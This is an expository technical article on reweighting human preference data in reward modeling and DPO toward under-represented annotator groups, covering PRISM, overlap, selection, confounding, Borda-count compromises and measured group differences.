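# Importance weighting preference data toward a subpopulation and its statistical limits

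## Preference data, reward models and the group to be fitted

Importance weighting of preference data is a way to make a language model reflect the preferences of a chosen group that supplied only a small part of the training data. Developers tune chat models on human judgments about which of two responses is better, but the people who make those judgments rarely resemble the people who will use the model. A developer who wants the model to suit users over 65, for example, may find only a few hundred relevant judgments among many thousands. Counting those judgments more heavily seems like an easy remedy. How well it works depends on how a judgment enters training and on what the developer wants the weights to achieve.

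### From a comparison to a reward

Developers usually fit language models to human preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on good example answers, collects people's comparisons between pairs of its responses, and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards but stay close to the fine-tuned model's. RLHF uses comparisons because most people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

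Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public collection of human ratings. An annotator asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The resulting training example is a triple of the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, and it does not include who made the choice.

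A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. To connect these numbers to choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can identify differences in reward but not its absolute level. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) also makes this point.

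Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing the average of a loss over the $n$ comparisons:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta), \qquad \ell_i(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

A comparison that the model already ranks correctly by a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while one that it ranks wrongly by the same gap adds 2.13, so the mistakes dominate the updates. In practice the reward model is a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score. If the developer trains only that last layer, the task reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model those vectors have 4,096 entries, so a developer with a few hundred judgments has far more coefficients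 to fit than judgments to fit them with.

Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) applies the same Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. It defines a response's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the tuned model to its probability under a fixed reference model. Both methods can therefore use the same triples with the same weights.

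Either way, there is one function $r$ for everybody. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard formula treats all annotators as sharing a single preference mechanism. Where groups disagree, the fitted reward is a compromise that depends on how many comparisons each group supplied. Suppose 80% of a small group prefer the first of two responses, but only 20% of everyone else do. If the small group supplies 5% of the comparisons, the pooled share preferring the first response is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23. A reward model that fits this share will score the first response about 1.2 points below the second, even though 80% of the small group prefer the first.

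### PRISM, and why there is so little like it

Most public preference data cannot be used to detect that disagreement, let alone correct it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that many preference judgments come from very small pools of annotators, sometimes inside the developer's own organization. In one volunteer pool it describes, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness dataset has 169,352 comparisons, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), but the public version does not link choices to individual annotators. *MixDPO* (2026), an experimental paper on varied preferences, notes that it also lacks demographic labels. Developers therefore cannot tell which group each annotator belongs to, which they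 would need to know to reweight the data by group.

PRISM is the main exception, and most experiments on reweighting annotators use it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking people through the crowdwork platform Prolific in late 2023. Each participant first filled in a survey covering age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. Of these participants, 1,396 then conversed with language models from a pool of 21. Each was asked for two conversations on any subject, two about their values, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the interface stored as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the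 number. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two responses per turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses, each linked to a participant's profile.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, convert scores into comparisons by pairing responses within a single turn and treating the higher-scored one as preferred, however small the gap. They do not compare scores across turns, because a 70 from one person may mean the same as a 50 from another. Four responses with distinct scores yield six pairs, all from one person looking at one prompt, so the number of training examples overstates the number of separate judgments.

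Sana and colleagues note that public preference datasets rarely include demographic records this detailed. This is probably partly because the records are burdensome to collect. Kirk's team needed ethics approval and informed consent, and had to check the text for personal information. They still warn that someone might re-identify participants, who discussed abortion, religion and disputes at work.

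Kirk and colleagues wanted census-matched samples for PRISM, but Prolific offered these only for the United Kingdom and the United States, and they added 33 smaller country studies. As a result, the two countries account for 42% of participants, and 64.6% of the whole sample is white. The sample includes 118 people from Africa, 60 from Asia and 50 from the Middle East, 94% of whom are from Israel. There are 31 Muslims and 5 Hindus. Zhang and colleagues report a median of 19 comparisons per annotator, counting each choice among the available responses as one comparison. The Muslim participants therefore made perhaps 600 choices in total, but these still reflect the tastes of only 31 people. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer multi-country dataset, describes PRISM as too small to train country-specific adaptors.

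Zhang and colleagues released a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, and 66% of all comparisons are in languages other than English. It is the better source for a group inside one of those five countries, but it has no annotators in any other country.

### Weighting the loss

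Once the records show who made each comparison, the developer can give each one its own weight:

$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

Nothing about this formula is special to demographic groups. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use a weighted loss of this kind to steer reward models toward expert prompts or toward science and coding questions, and let an optimizer find the weights. For a target group there is a more direct recipe. Write $p(z)$ for the probability of comparison $z$ in the data and $q(z)$ for its probability in the target distribution, meaning the mix of comparisons the developer wishes the data had contained. Then

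$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell] = \sum_z q(z)\,\ell(z) = \sum_z p(z)\,\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,\ell(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\!\left[\frac{q}{p}\,\ell\right]$$

The proof only requires multiplying and dividing by $p(z)$, as in the middle step. This turns an average over people the developer did not sample enough into a weighted average over the people in the data, with importance weight $q/p$. The division fails if $p(z)$ is zero where $q(z)$ is not, so everything that can occur in the target must be able to occur in the data. This condition is called overlap. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace this use of the identity for training predictive models to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

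When the data and the target differ only in how common each group is, every comparison from group $g$ gets the same weight, $q_g/p_g$, which is the group's share of the target divided by its share of the data. This requires the comparisons collected from each group to be typical of that group. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) study this setting in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*.

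If a developer wants the two groups from before, with 5% and 95% of the data, to count for half each, the small group's weight is 0.5/0.05 = 10 and the large group's is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, the small group's 50 then have a total weight of 500, as do the large group's 950. The average weight is still 1. Each comparison from the small group, including any that was labeled carelessly, affects the loss as much as 19 from the large group. The identity holds in expectation but does not limit the error in a particular finite sample. Uneven weights lower the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same variance.

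The result can depend on whether a group's share of the data is measured in annotators or in comparisons, since the two shares differ when some people rate more than others. Sana and colleagues divide each person's weight by the number of comparisons that person supplied, so that prolific raters do not count for more. The weights have to use the same unit for a group's data share and its target share.

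### Matching a population or fitting a group

Developers reweight annotators for two different purposes, which discussions of "representative" feedback often conflate. The first is to make the pool match a whole population. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a philosophical analysis, calls a pool representative if its membership roughly tracks the population's demographic diversity. Sana, Wu and Wells pursue this aim by weighting PRISM's annotators toward the make-up of US adults on seven attributes. The second purpose is to fit the preferences of one group, so that the reward is right for its members regardless of what others prefer.

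A model can match a population's preferences overall and still fit the groups within it badly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where one group chooses option A 80% of the time and the other chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts the overall 50% exactly, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. Kirk and colleagues found a milder discrepancy when they let random sets of 100 participants pick a favourite model for everyone. Sets made up only of white participants appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than representative sets did, but worse for people who were not white.

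Fitting one group is also the harder statistical problem. The running example shows how much harder if we assume that the 1,000 comparisons are independent judgments of that same pair of responses, 50 of them from the small group. We can then compare what the weighted data estimate under four targets.

| Target share of the small group | Weights (small, large) | Estimated share preferring the first response | Standard error |
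|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in the data | 1 and 1 | 0.23 | 0.013 |
| 10%, a population where it is one person in ten | 2 and 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.013 |
| 50% | 10 and 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.029 |
| 100%, the group alone | 20 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.057 |

Doubling the group's share to match a population barely increases the standard error here, because the noise in the group's 50 judgments is multiplied by one tenth in the total. When the estimate is for the group alone, that noise counts in full, and the standard error is more than four times as large. The last row gives the large group a weight of zero, which is the same as deleting its data, so weighting purely for the small group leaves the developer with only 50 comparisons. The half-and-half target is common in practice, but it doesn't estimate the small group's preference, and it matches no population unless the groups are of equal size. Its estimate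 of 0.50 implies indifference, although each group has a preference.

A real reward model has thousands of coefficients to estimate instead of one share, which makes the shortage worse. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), a proposal for learning from several groups at once, warns that estimating a minority's reward from its own few comparisons can give extremely inaccurate results. Defining the group more narrowly adds to the problem. Wu and Bodhwani note that an estimate by age, gender and religion together may rest on far fewer respondents than one by gender. The large group's comparisons can still help where the two groups have the same preferences, and giving those comparisons partial weight is a crude way of assuming that they often do.

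## What reweighting assumes about the target group

A developer can compute a weighted loss from any dataset that records who made each comparison. Whether the resulting reward fits the target group depends on four further claims about people and texts:

1. Overlap holds, so every kind of person, prompt and response that matters in the target also occurs in the data.
2. Annotators with the same recorded attributes have the same preferences on average, whether or not they joined the pool.
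3. The groups judged comparable prompts and responses, or the developer corrects for the difference.
4. A single reward function can serve the weighted mixture of groups.

If all four assumptions hold, minimizing the weighted loss with enough data gives a reward that suits the target group. The standard theory of importance weighting starts from covariate shift, a simpler situation that leaves out the main difficulty with preferences.

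### Why disagreement is not covariate shift

Under covariate shift, some inputs are more common in the target group than in the data, but the distribution of labels for any given input stays the same. As Kimura and Hino show, the importance weight then depends only on the input. In preference data, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the annotator's choice. If the data contains too few medical questions, for example, the developer could give medical comparisons more weight. This assumes the target users would choose between those responses as the annotators did.

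That assumption fails when groups disagree about the same pair. Write $u$ for the prompt with its two responses and $g$ for the annotator's group. The share of people who prefer the first response is then

$$P(\text{first} \mid u) = \sum_g P(g \mid u)\,P(\text{first} \mid u, g)$$

Changing the mix of groups changes this share even if nobody changes their mind. In the running example, the share rises from 0.23 to 0.50 when the small group counts for half. But all 1,000 comparisons concern the same pair, so a weight that depends only on the prompt and responses is the same for every comparison and leaves the share at 0.23.

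The group has to enter the weights:

$$w(u,g) = \frac{q(u,g)}{p(u,g)} = \frac{q_g}{p_g}\cdot\frac{q(u \mid g)}{p(u \mid g)}$$

The factor $q_g/p_g$ is the group weight introduced earlier. The other factor corrects for differences between the prompts and responses that the group's members compared and those in the target. It equals 1 if the two have the same distribution.

Now suppose the target is one group, $a$, and the records show who belongs to it. As in the last row of the earlier table, every other group then gets a weight of zero. If group $a$ supplied $n_a$ of the $n$ comparisons and its prompts need no correction, each of its own comparisons gets the weight $n/n_a$, and

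$$L_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in a}\frac{n}{n_a}\,\ell_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i \in a}\ell_i(\theta)$$

With exact weights, the reweighted loss is the ordinary loss on the group's own data, so the model learns nothing from anyone else's data. Better weight estimation can't help, because the weights are already known.

Giving outsiders partial weight brings their comparisons back in, but weighting by group was unnecessary where they share the group's preferences, and where they don't, their comparisons pull the reward away from those preferences. If nobody recorded membership, the developer must weight people by how likely they are to belong, which adds errors from the inferred labels.

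### People and responses missing from the data

Overlap fails most plainly when a group is absent from the data. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, give the example of a heart-failure dataset that includes only men. No choice of weights can make it match the sex distribution of the general population. With preference data the gap can be harder to spot, because a pool may look balanced on each attribute separately. Sana and colleagues set their quotas one attribute at a time, and a pool can meet such quotas for women and for Muslims without including any Muslim women.

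A group can also have many annotators who never see a response they would like. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the language model never produces the religious answer, no annotator can choose it, and the data contain no comparison involving it to reweight.

Zhang and colleagues measured how common this is by asking 21 language models everyday questions and drawing sets of four responses, the most that annotators usually see at once. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that leaned toward traditional values, and 30% included one that leaned toward "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security. Yet in their survey of 15,000 people in five countries, a substantial share in every country preferred such responses. When the researchers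 prompted one model to write four responses that represent diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Four common training methods learned these preferences poorly from PRISM's original responses, and all improved substantially with the more varied ones. For many groups, then, a lack of varied responses may be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of annotators.

Overlap can't hold literally for text, since annotators judge only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that it has to hold for the features that determine people's choices, such as truthfulness or length. To test this, they used UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored model responses, and defined a true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They built training sets of 15,000 comparisons that differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated,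 then tested the reward models on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy was 64.5% when the training scores were uncorrelated and 57.8% when the correlation was 0.9. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63. If a group's few comparisons all involve responses that are both formal and accurate, multiplying their weight by ten won't reveal which of the two its members care about.

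### Members who never joined

Weighting lets the annotators from a group stand in for everyone else in it. Kimura and Hino give the condition under which this works, from a 2004 theorem by Bianca Zadrozny: once we know the input, whether an example enters the data must not depend on its label. For annotators, with the group counted as part of the input, the condition is

$$P(\text{joined} \mid u, g, \text{choice}) = P(\text{joined} \mid u, g)$$

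Reweighting assumes that, among people in the same group, those who would choose the first response are as likely to join the sample as those who would choose the second.

There are good reasons to doubt that paid online annotators represent the rest of their group. People over 65 who do crowdwork are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age, and may want different things from a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues report that 84% of PRISM participants had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product. Giving the older participants a weight of 10 multiplies their influence by ten, but still leaves out the preferences of older people who would never have signed up.

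Dockès and colleagues use a simulated medical example to show why the reason for selection matters. A program estimates tumor size from the brightness of a scan, which depends on both the tumor and the dose of a contrast agent. If the researchers discard scans because of how they look, the relation between brightness and size stays the same in the remaining data, and weighting can correct the imbalance. If patients who received a low dose tend to drop out, a scan of a given brightness goes with a smaller tumor in the data than in the population, and weighting by brightness doesn't correct the error. In preference data, comfort with technology could act like the dose, since it may affect both who joins and what they prefer, and few datasets record it.

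A group can disagree internally without breaking the condition. Zhang and colleagues found wide differences in values within every country they surveyed, but a random sample of a divided group still gives a correct average for it. The condition fails when people on one side of the division are more likely to join. To detect this, a developer would need at least a small sample recruited in some other way, because the preference data include no choices by people who stayed away. Sana and colleagues also acknowledge that demographic records are only a rough guide to values. In their "U.S." panel, 56 of the 145 raters were in the United States.

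### Prompts that annotators write themselves

In many datasets, the annotators write the prompts and then judge the responses, so groups differ in both what they judge and how they judge it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as confounding, where one trait of the user affects both the prompt and the preference. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers more than other users do. The data then contain many detailed medical answers that experts approved of, but little evidence of what other users would think of them. Giving the other users more weight mostly adds weight to their judgments about non-medical subjects.

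PRISM has this problem to a moderate degree. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of its opening prompts into 22 topics and found that some aspects of participants' identities predicted which topics they raised. Older participants, for instance, asked about elections and travel more often than younger ones, though people of varied backgrounds wrote prompts on every topic. Participants' tastes also affected which responses they judged. Each conversation continued with the participant's highest-rated model, so two people who asked the same question could go on to judge answers from different models.

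Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much harm confounding can do, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Half of the dataset contains ordinary requests for help, with labels for the more helpful response. The other half contains prompts meant to provoke harmful behavior, with labels for the more harmless response. An augmented version adds synthetic labels so that every pair is labeled for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers treated which of these two aims a user has as a trait of that user. They varied how often the aim matched the type of prompt, from half the time, when there is no confounding, to always, as in the original data. Each of the six training sets had 30,000 comparisons, split equally between the two aims.

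All three kinds of reward model received the user's aim as an input. The basic model added the aim to its other inputs. The two-headed model computed one set of features for everyone and used a separate output for each aim. The adversarial model also had a second network that predicted the aim from those features, and the model's training discouraged features that made the aim easy to predict. The table gives percent accuracy on new pairs, where random guessing would score 50.

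| How often aim and prompt matched in training | Mismatched pairs, basic | Mismatched pairs, two-headed | Mismatched pairs, adversarial | Matched pairs, basic | Matched pairs, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.3 |
| 70% | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.6 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 68.4 |

When aim and prompt always matched in the training data, all three models did little better than chance on combinations absent from training, even with each user's aim as an input. Accuracy on matched pairs rose as the confounding got worse. A developer who tests a reward model only on more data of the same kind would therefore see higher accuracy and not notice that the model could no longer predict a group's judgments of other people's prompts.

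The experiment did not test reweighting, but we can use the formula for $w(u,g)$ to work out what it could do here. If 90% of the training pairs match, a developer who knows the type of each prompt can give mismatched pairs a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and matched pairs 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. That restores an even split, but training then relies heavily on a tenth of the data. If 100% match, there are no mismatched pairs to weight. The more reliable remedy is to have different groups judge the same material. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts and responses to people at random. In Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had at least 10 annotators judge each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so groups can be compared directly on the same question.

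### One reward for several groups

Even if the data pass all these tests, the developer still trains one reward function on a mixture of people without giving it their identities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's inputs. They prove that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that here equals the average probability that a person drawn from the mixture prefers the response to another one. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward function that can take any shape, and comparisons that cover all pairs of responses equally often.

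An example shows how such a ranking can suit neither group. A user asks what to cook for dinner, and the four possible responses are a very hot curry, pork chops, plain rice and dry toast. The small group loves hot curry and avoids pork, so its members rank the responses curry, rice, toast, pork. The large group loves pork and can't stand hot food, so its members rank them pork, rice, toast, curry. The Borda counts depend on the small group's share of the weighted data.

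| Response | Small group has 5% | Small group has 50% | Small group has 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot curry | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Pork chops | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Plain rice | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Dry toast | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Without weights, the language model learns to recommend pork, the small group's last choice. If the developer weights the groups equally, the model recommends plain rice to everyone. It recommends curry only when the small group has more than two thirds of the total weight.

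Rice can also win even when it is worth less on average than curry or pork. If each group values its favourite at 10, rice at 2, toast at 1 and the remaining dish at 0, then under equal weights curry and pork average 5 and rice averages 2. Rice still scores highest because everybody prefers it to toast. Without toast, the other three responses would tie at 0.50. The reward that reweighting produces therefore depends partly on which bad responses happened to be in the comparisons.

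The Borda count doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which seriously harms the few who need them. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons, even with unlimited data. A developer can raise the low-income students' weight until the chatbot mentions the grants again, but must use other evidence to judge how much weight their need justifies.

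Averaging does less harm when the differences between people are unsystematic. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches average value if people's departures from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses. Random carelessness might meet these conditions, but differences in values between groups generally won't, because members of a group depart from the average in the same direction on many responses. Giving all the weight to a single group doesn't remove the problem, since that group may itself contain factions.

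Siththaranjan and colleagues saw a similar compromise in real reward models, again using Anthropic's data. They measured how often each model rated a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, and how accurately it judged helpfulness on ordinary comparisons. The model trained only on helpfulness labels rated the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time and had a helpfulness accuracy of 72.6%. The model trained only on harmlessness labels rated the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, but its helpfulness accuracy of 49.5% was no better than chance. The model trained on both sets of labels scored 25.1% and 68.2%, worse on each measure than the model trained only for that measure. Reweighting the data would probably move the combined model closer to one of the single-label models or the other, without matching both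 at once.

### When weights matter at all

Whether weighting helps under covariate shift depends largely on whether the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true probabilities. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that with a misspecified model and very large samples, the best weight is the full ratio of target to data probabilities. A straight line fitted to a curve, for instance, can be accurate only over part of the curve's range, and the weights determine which part. If the model is correctly specified, equal weights are best in large samples. For moderate samples with some misspecification, the best weights lie between equal weights and the full ratio.

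Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, strengthened the result for correctly specified models. They proved that ordinary unweighted training has an excess loss on the target of about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

and that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor once the sample is large enough. Here $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how precisely the data pin down the parameters, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ how much errors in the parameters matter in the target. Their theorem covers logistic regression, which is what reward modeling becomes when the developer trains only the last layer. The corresponding bound for weighted training is never smaller, because weights discard precision without correcting any bias. With a misspecified model the advantage can reverse.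 Ge and colleagues show that there are cases where unweighted training settles on the wrong answer however much data it has, while weighted training finds the best available one.

Dockès and colleagues found both effects in UK Biobank health records. They trained models on 90,000 mostly younger people to predict who smoked, then tested them on 9,000 older ones. Weighting improved a simple linear model but made a more flexible one worse. They explain that a flexible model can already capture the right pattern at every age, so weights only add noise.

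A large, flexible reward model may not need weights for prompts that are merely rare in the data. Weights still matter when groups disagree. If one group prefers a response over another 80% of the time and a second group does so 20% of the time, a reward that depends only on the prompt and response cannot match both. A bigger network doesn't help, because the missing information is the annotator's group. The model stays misspecified, and the weights determine which group's preferences it fits more closely.

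The developer could instead give the reward model the group as an input, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did with the user's aim. The model can then assign the same response a different reward for each group. If such a model is correctly specified and every group occurs in the data, the theorem of Ge and colleagues is a reason to train it without weights. The small group's 50 comparisons would still be the only direct evidence of where its preferences differ from everyone else's.

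## How far the preferences of groups differ

Weighting by group helps only where the groups' preferences differ, so its value depends on how large those differences are. The running example assumes a gap of 60 percentage points on one pair of responses. Researchers who compared real groups over many prompts found much smaller gaps.

### Agreement with reward models

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on responses that PRISM participants had scored. For each group, it calculated an agreement rate, the share of pairs on which the model and the participant preferred the same response. The gap for an attribute such as age is the highest agreement rate among age groups minus the lowest. The table gives these gaps in percentage points.

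| Attribute | Range of gaps across the nine models | Median gap | People in the smallest group compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 2.3 | 20 |
| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 | 3.1 | 21 |
| Employment | 1.3–5.3 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 4.4 | 95 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 4.4 | 3 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 5.8 | 43 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 6.0 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 7.4 | 5 |
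| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 10.1 | 3 |

Groups appear to differ most by religion, but that gap is the difference between the highest and lowest agreement rates among ten groups, four of which have ten people or fewer. The three Sikh participants' scores yield roughly 140 pairs, so their agreement rate has a standard error of about 4 points even if we treat every pair as independent. Subtracting the lowest of ten such rates from the highest counts some of that noise as a difference between groups. The figures for age and location are more credible because no group is that small. For location, seven of the nine models gave p-values below one in a million, but these overstate the certainty because the test treats each participant's 50 or so pairs as independent.

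An agreement gap is also not quite a difference in preferences. Write $m(u)$ for the response that the reward model prefers in pair $u$. If groups $a$ and $b$ judged the same pairs, the gap between their agreement rates would be

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[P_a(m(u)) - P_b(m(u))\big]$$

where $P_a(m(u))$ is the share of group $a$ that prefers the model's choice. Differences in opposite directions cancel. If group $a$ is 20 points more likely than group $b$ to side with the model on half the pairs and 20 points less likely on the other half, the agreement gap is zero. PRISM's participants mostly judged answers to their own prompts, which can cause the opposite error. Two groups with identical tastes will show a gap if one of them asks questions whose answers are harder to tell apart.

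Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, instead used fixed questions from OpinionQA, a collection of 493 survey questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans in 60 overlapping demographic groups. Elle had seven reward models score every possible answer, converted the scores into probabilities, and measured how closely these matched each group's real answers. The models tended to match the same groups best. When Elle ranked the groups by how well each model matched them, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.91 among income groups but only 0.3 among ethnic groups. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

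The consistent order of the groups is good evidence that reward models lean toward particular groups, but weak evidence about how far apart the groups are. Elle found that how closely a reward model matched a group depended far more on the model than on the group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 for one model to 0.93 for another.

### Judgments of the same responses

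For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses from a common pool, all to prompts about gender. Participants rated five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. In a regression that included country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and people aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than younger people did.

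If the percentages are changes in odds, which is what regressions of this type estimate, they amount to about 5, 9 and 13 percentage points on a judgment that would otherwise split evenly. These are among the larger effects. Excluding country, only 7 of the 20 combinations of an attribute and a quality showed a significant difference.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models tuned on Black participants'. The researchers describe these differences as 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points. In each comparison, the models that scored worse were tuned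 on ratings from the group that had judged the original responses more leniently.

GPT-4o-mini assigned those scores, so we can't tell from the experiment whether women preferred the models tuned on women's ratings. The treatment of conflicting ratings also mattered more than the choice of group. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to an untuned model, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's rating.

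Rankings of chatbots can make group differences look larger. Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models separately by region and found that Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, while LLaMA 7B fell seven places in Asia. But when they drew random samples of 100 people, they could barely distinguish the ten best models, and PRISM has only about 60 participants from Asia, so much of a seven-place move could be due to chance.

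In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) reduced that noise by recruiting 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. On average, a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. However, many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preferences could move one of them several places.

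Age divided people more than ethnicity in this experiment, while Li and colleagues found the reverse. The two teams sampled different countries and measured different things, so developers have no settled ranking of attributes to rely on.

### Differences inside a group

When the average preferences of two groups differ only slightly, members of each group can still differ widely from one another. Suppose 55% of group A prefer a formal answer to a casual one, compared with 45% of an equally large group B. A developer who wants the average preference of group A needs to know about this 10-point gap. But someone who guesses each person's choice from their group's majority will be right only 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Over five choices with this same split, if each person's choices are independent, 74% of group A would depart from their group's majority at least twice.

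We can divide the variation in choices into a part between groups and a part within them. For two equally large groups with shares $p_a$ and $p_b$, a gap of $d = p_a - p_b$ and an overall share of $\bar p$,

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{d^2}{4}}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\frac{p_a(1-p_a) + p_b(1-p_b)}{2}}_{\text{within groups}}$$

When the overall split is even, the left side is 1/4, so group membership accounts for a fraction $d^2$ of the variation.

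| Shares preferring the first response | Gap in points | Variation between groups | Correct guesses from the group's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 5 | 0.25% | 52.5% |
| 55% and 45% | 10 | 1% | 55% |
| 60% and 40% | 20 | 4% | 60% |
| 80% and 20% | 60 | 36% | 80% |

Real groups are closer to the top of this table than to the bottom. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within six groups and found a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that 14 people, seven of them religious, asked almost the same question about whether God exists but still differed individually in which answers they liked. No model was the first choice of more than 45% of the US participants who saw it. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports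 a similar pattern in four content-moderation datasets, where individual annotators disagreed with the majority 26% to 47% of the time.

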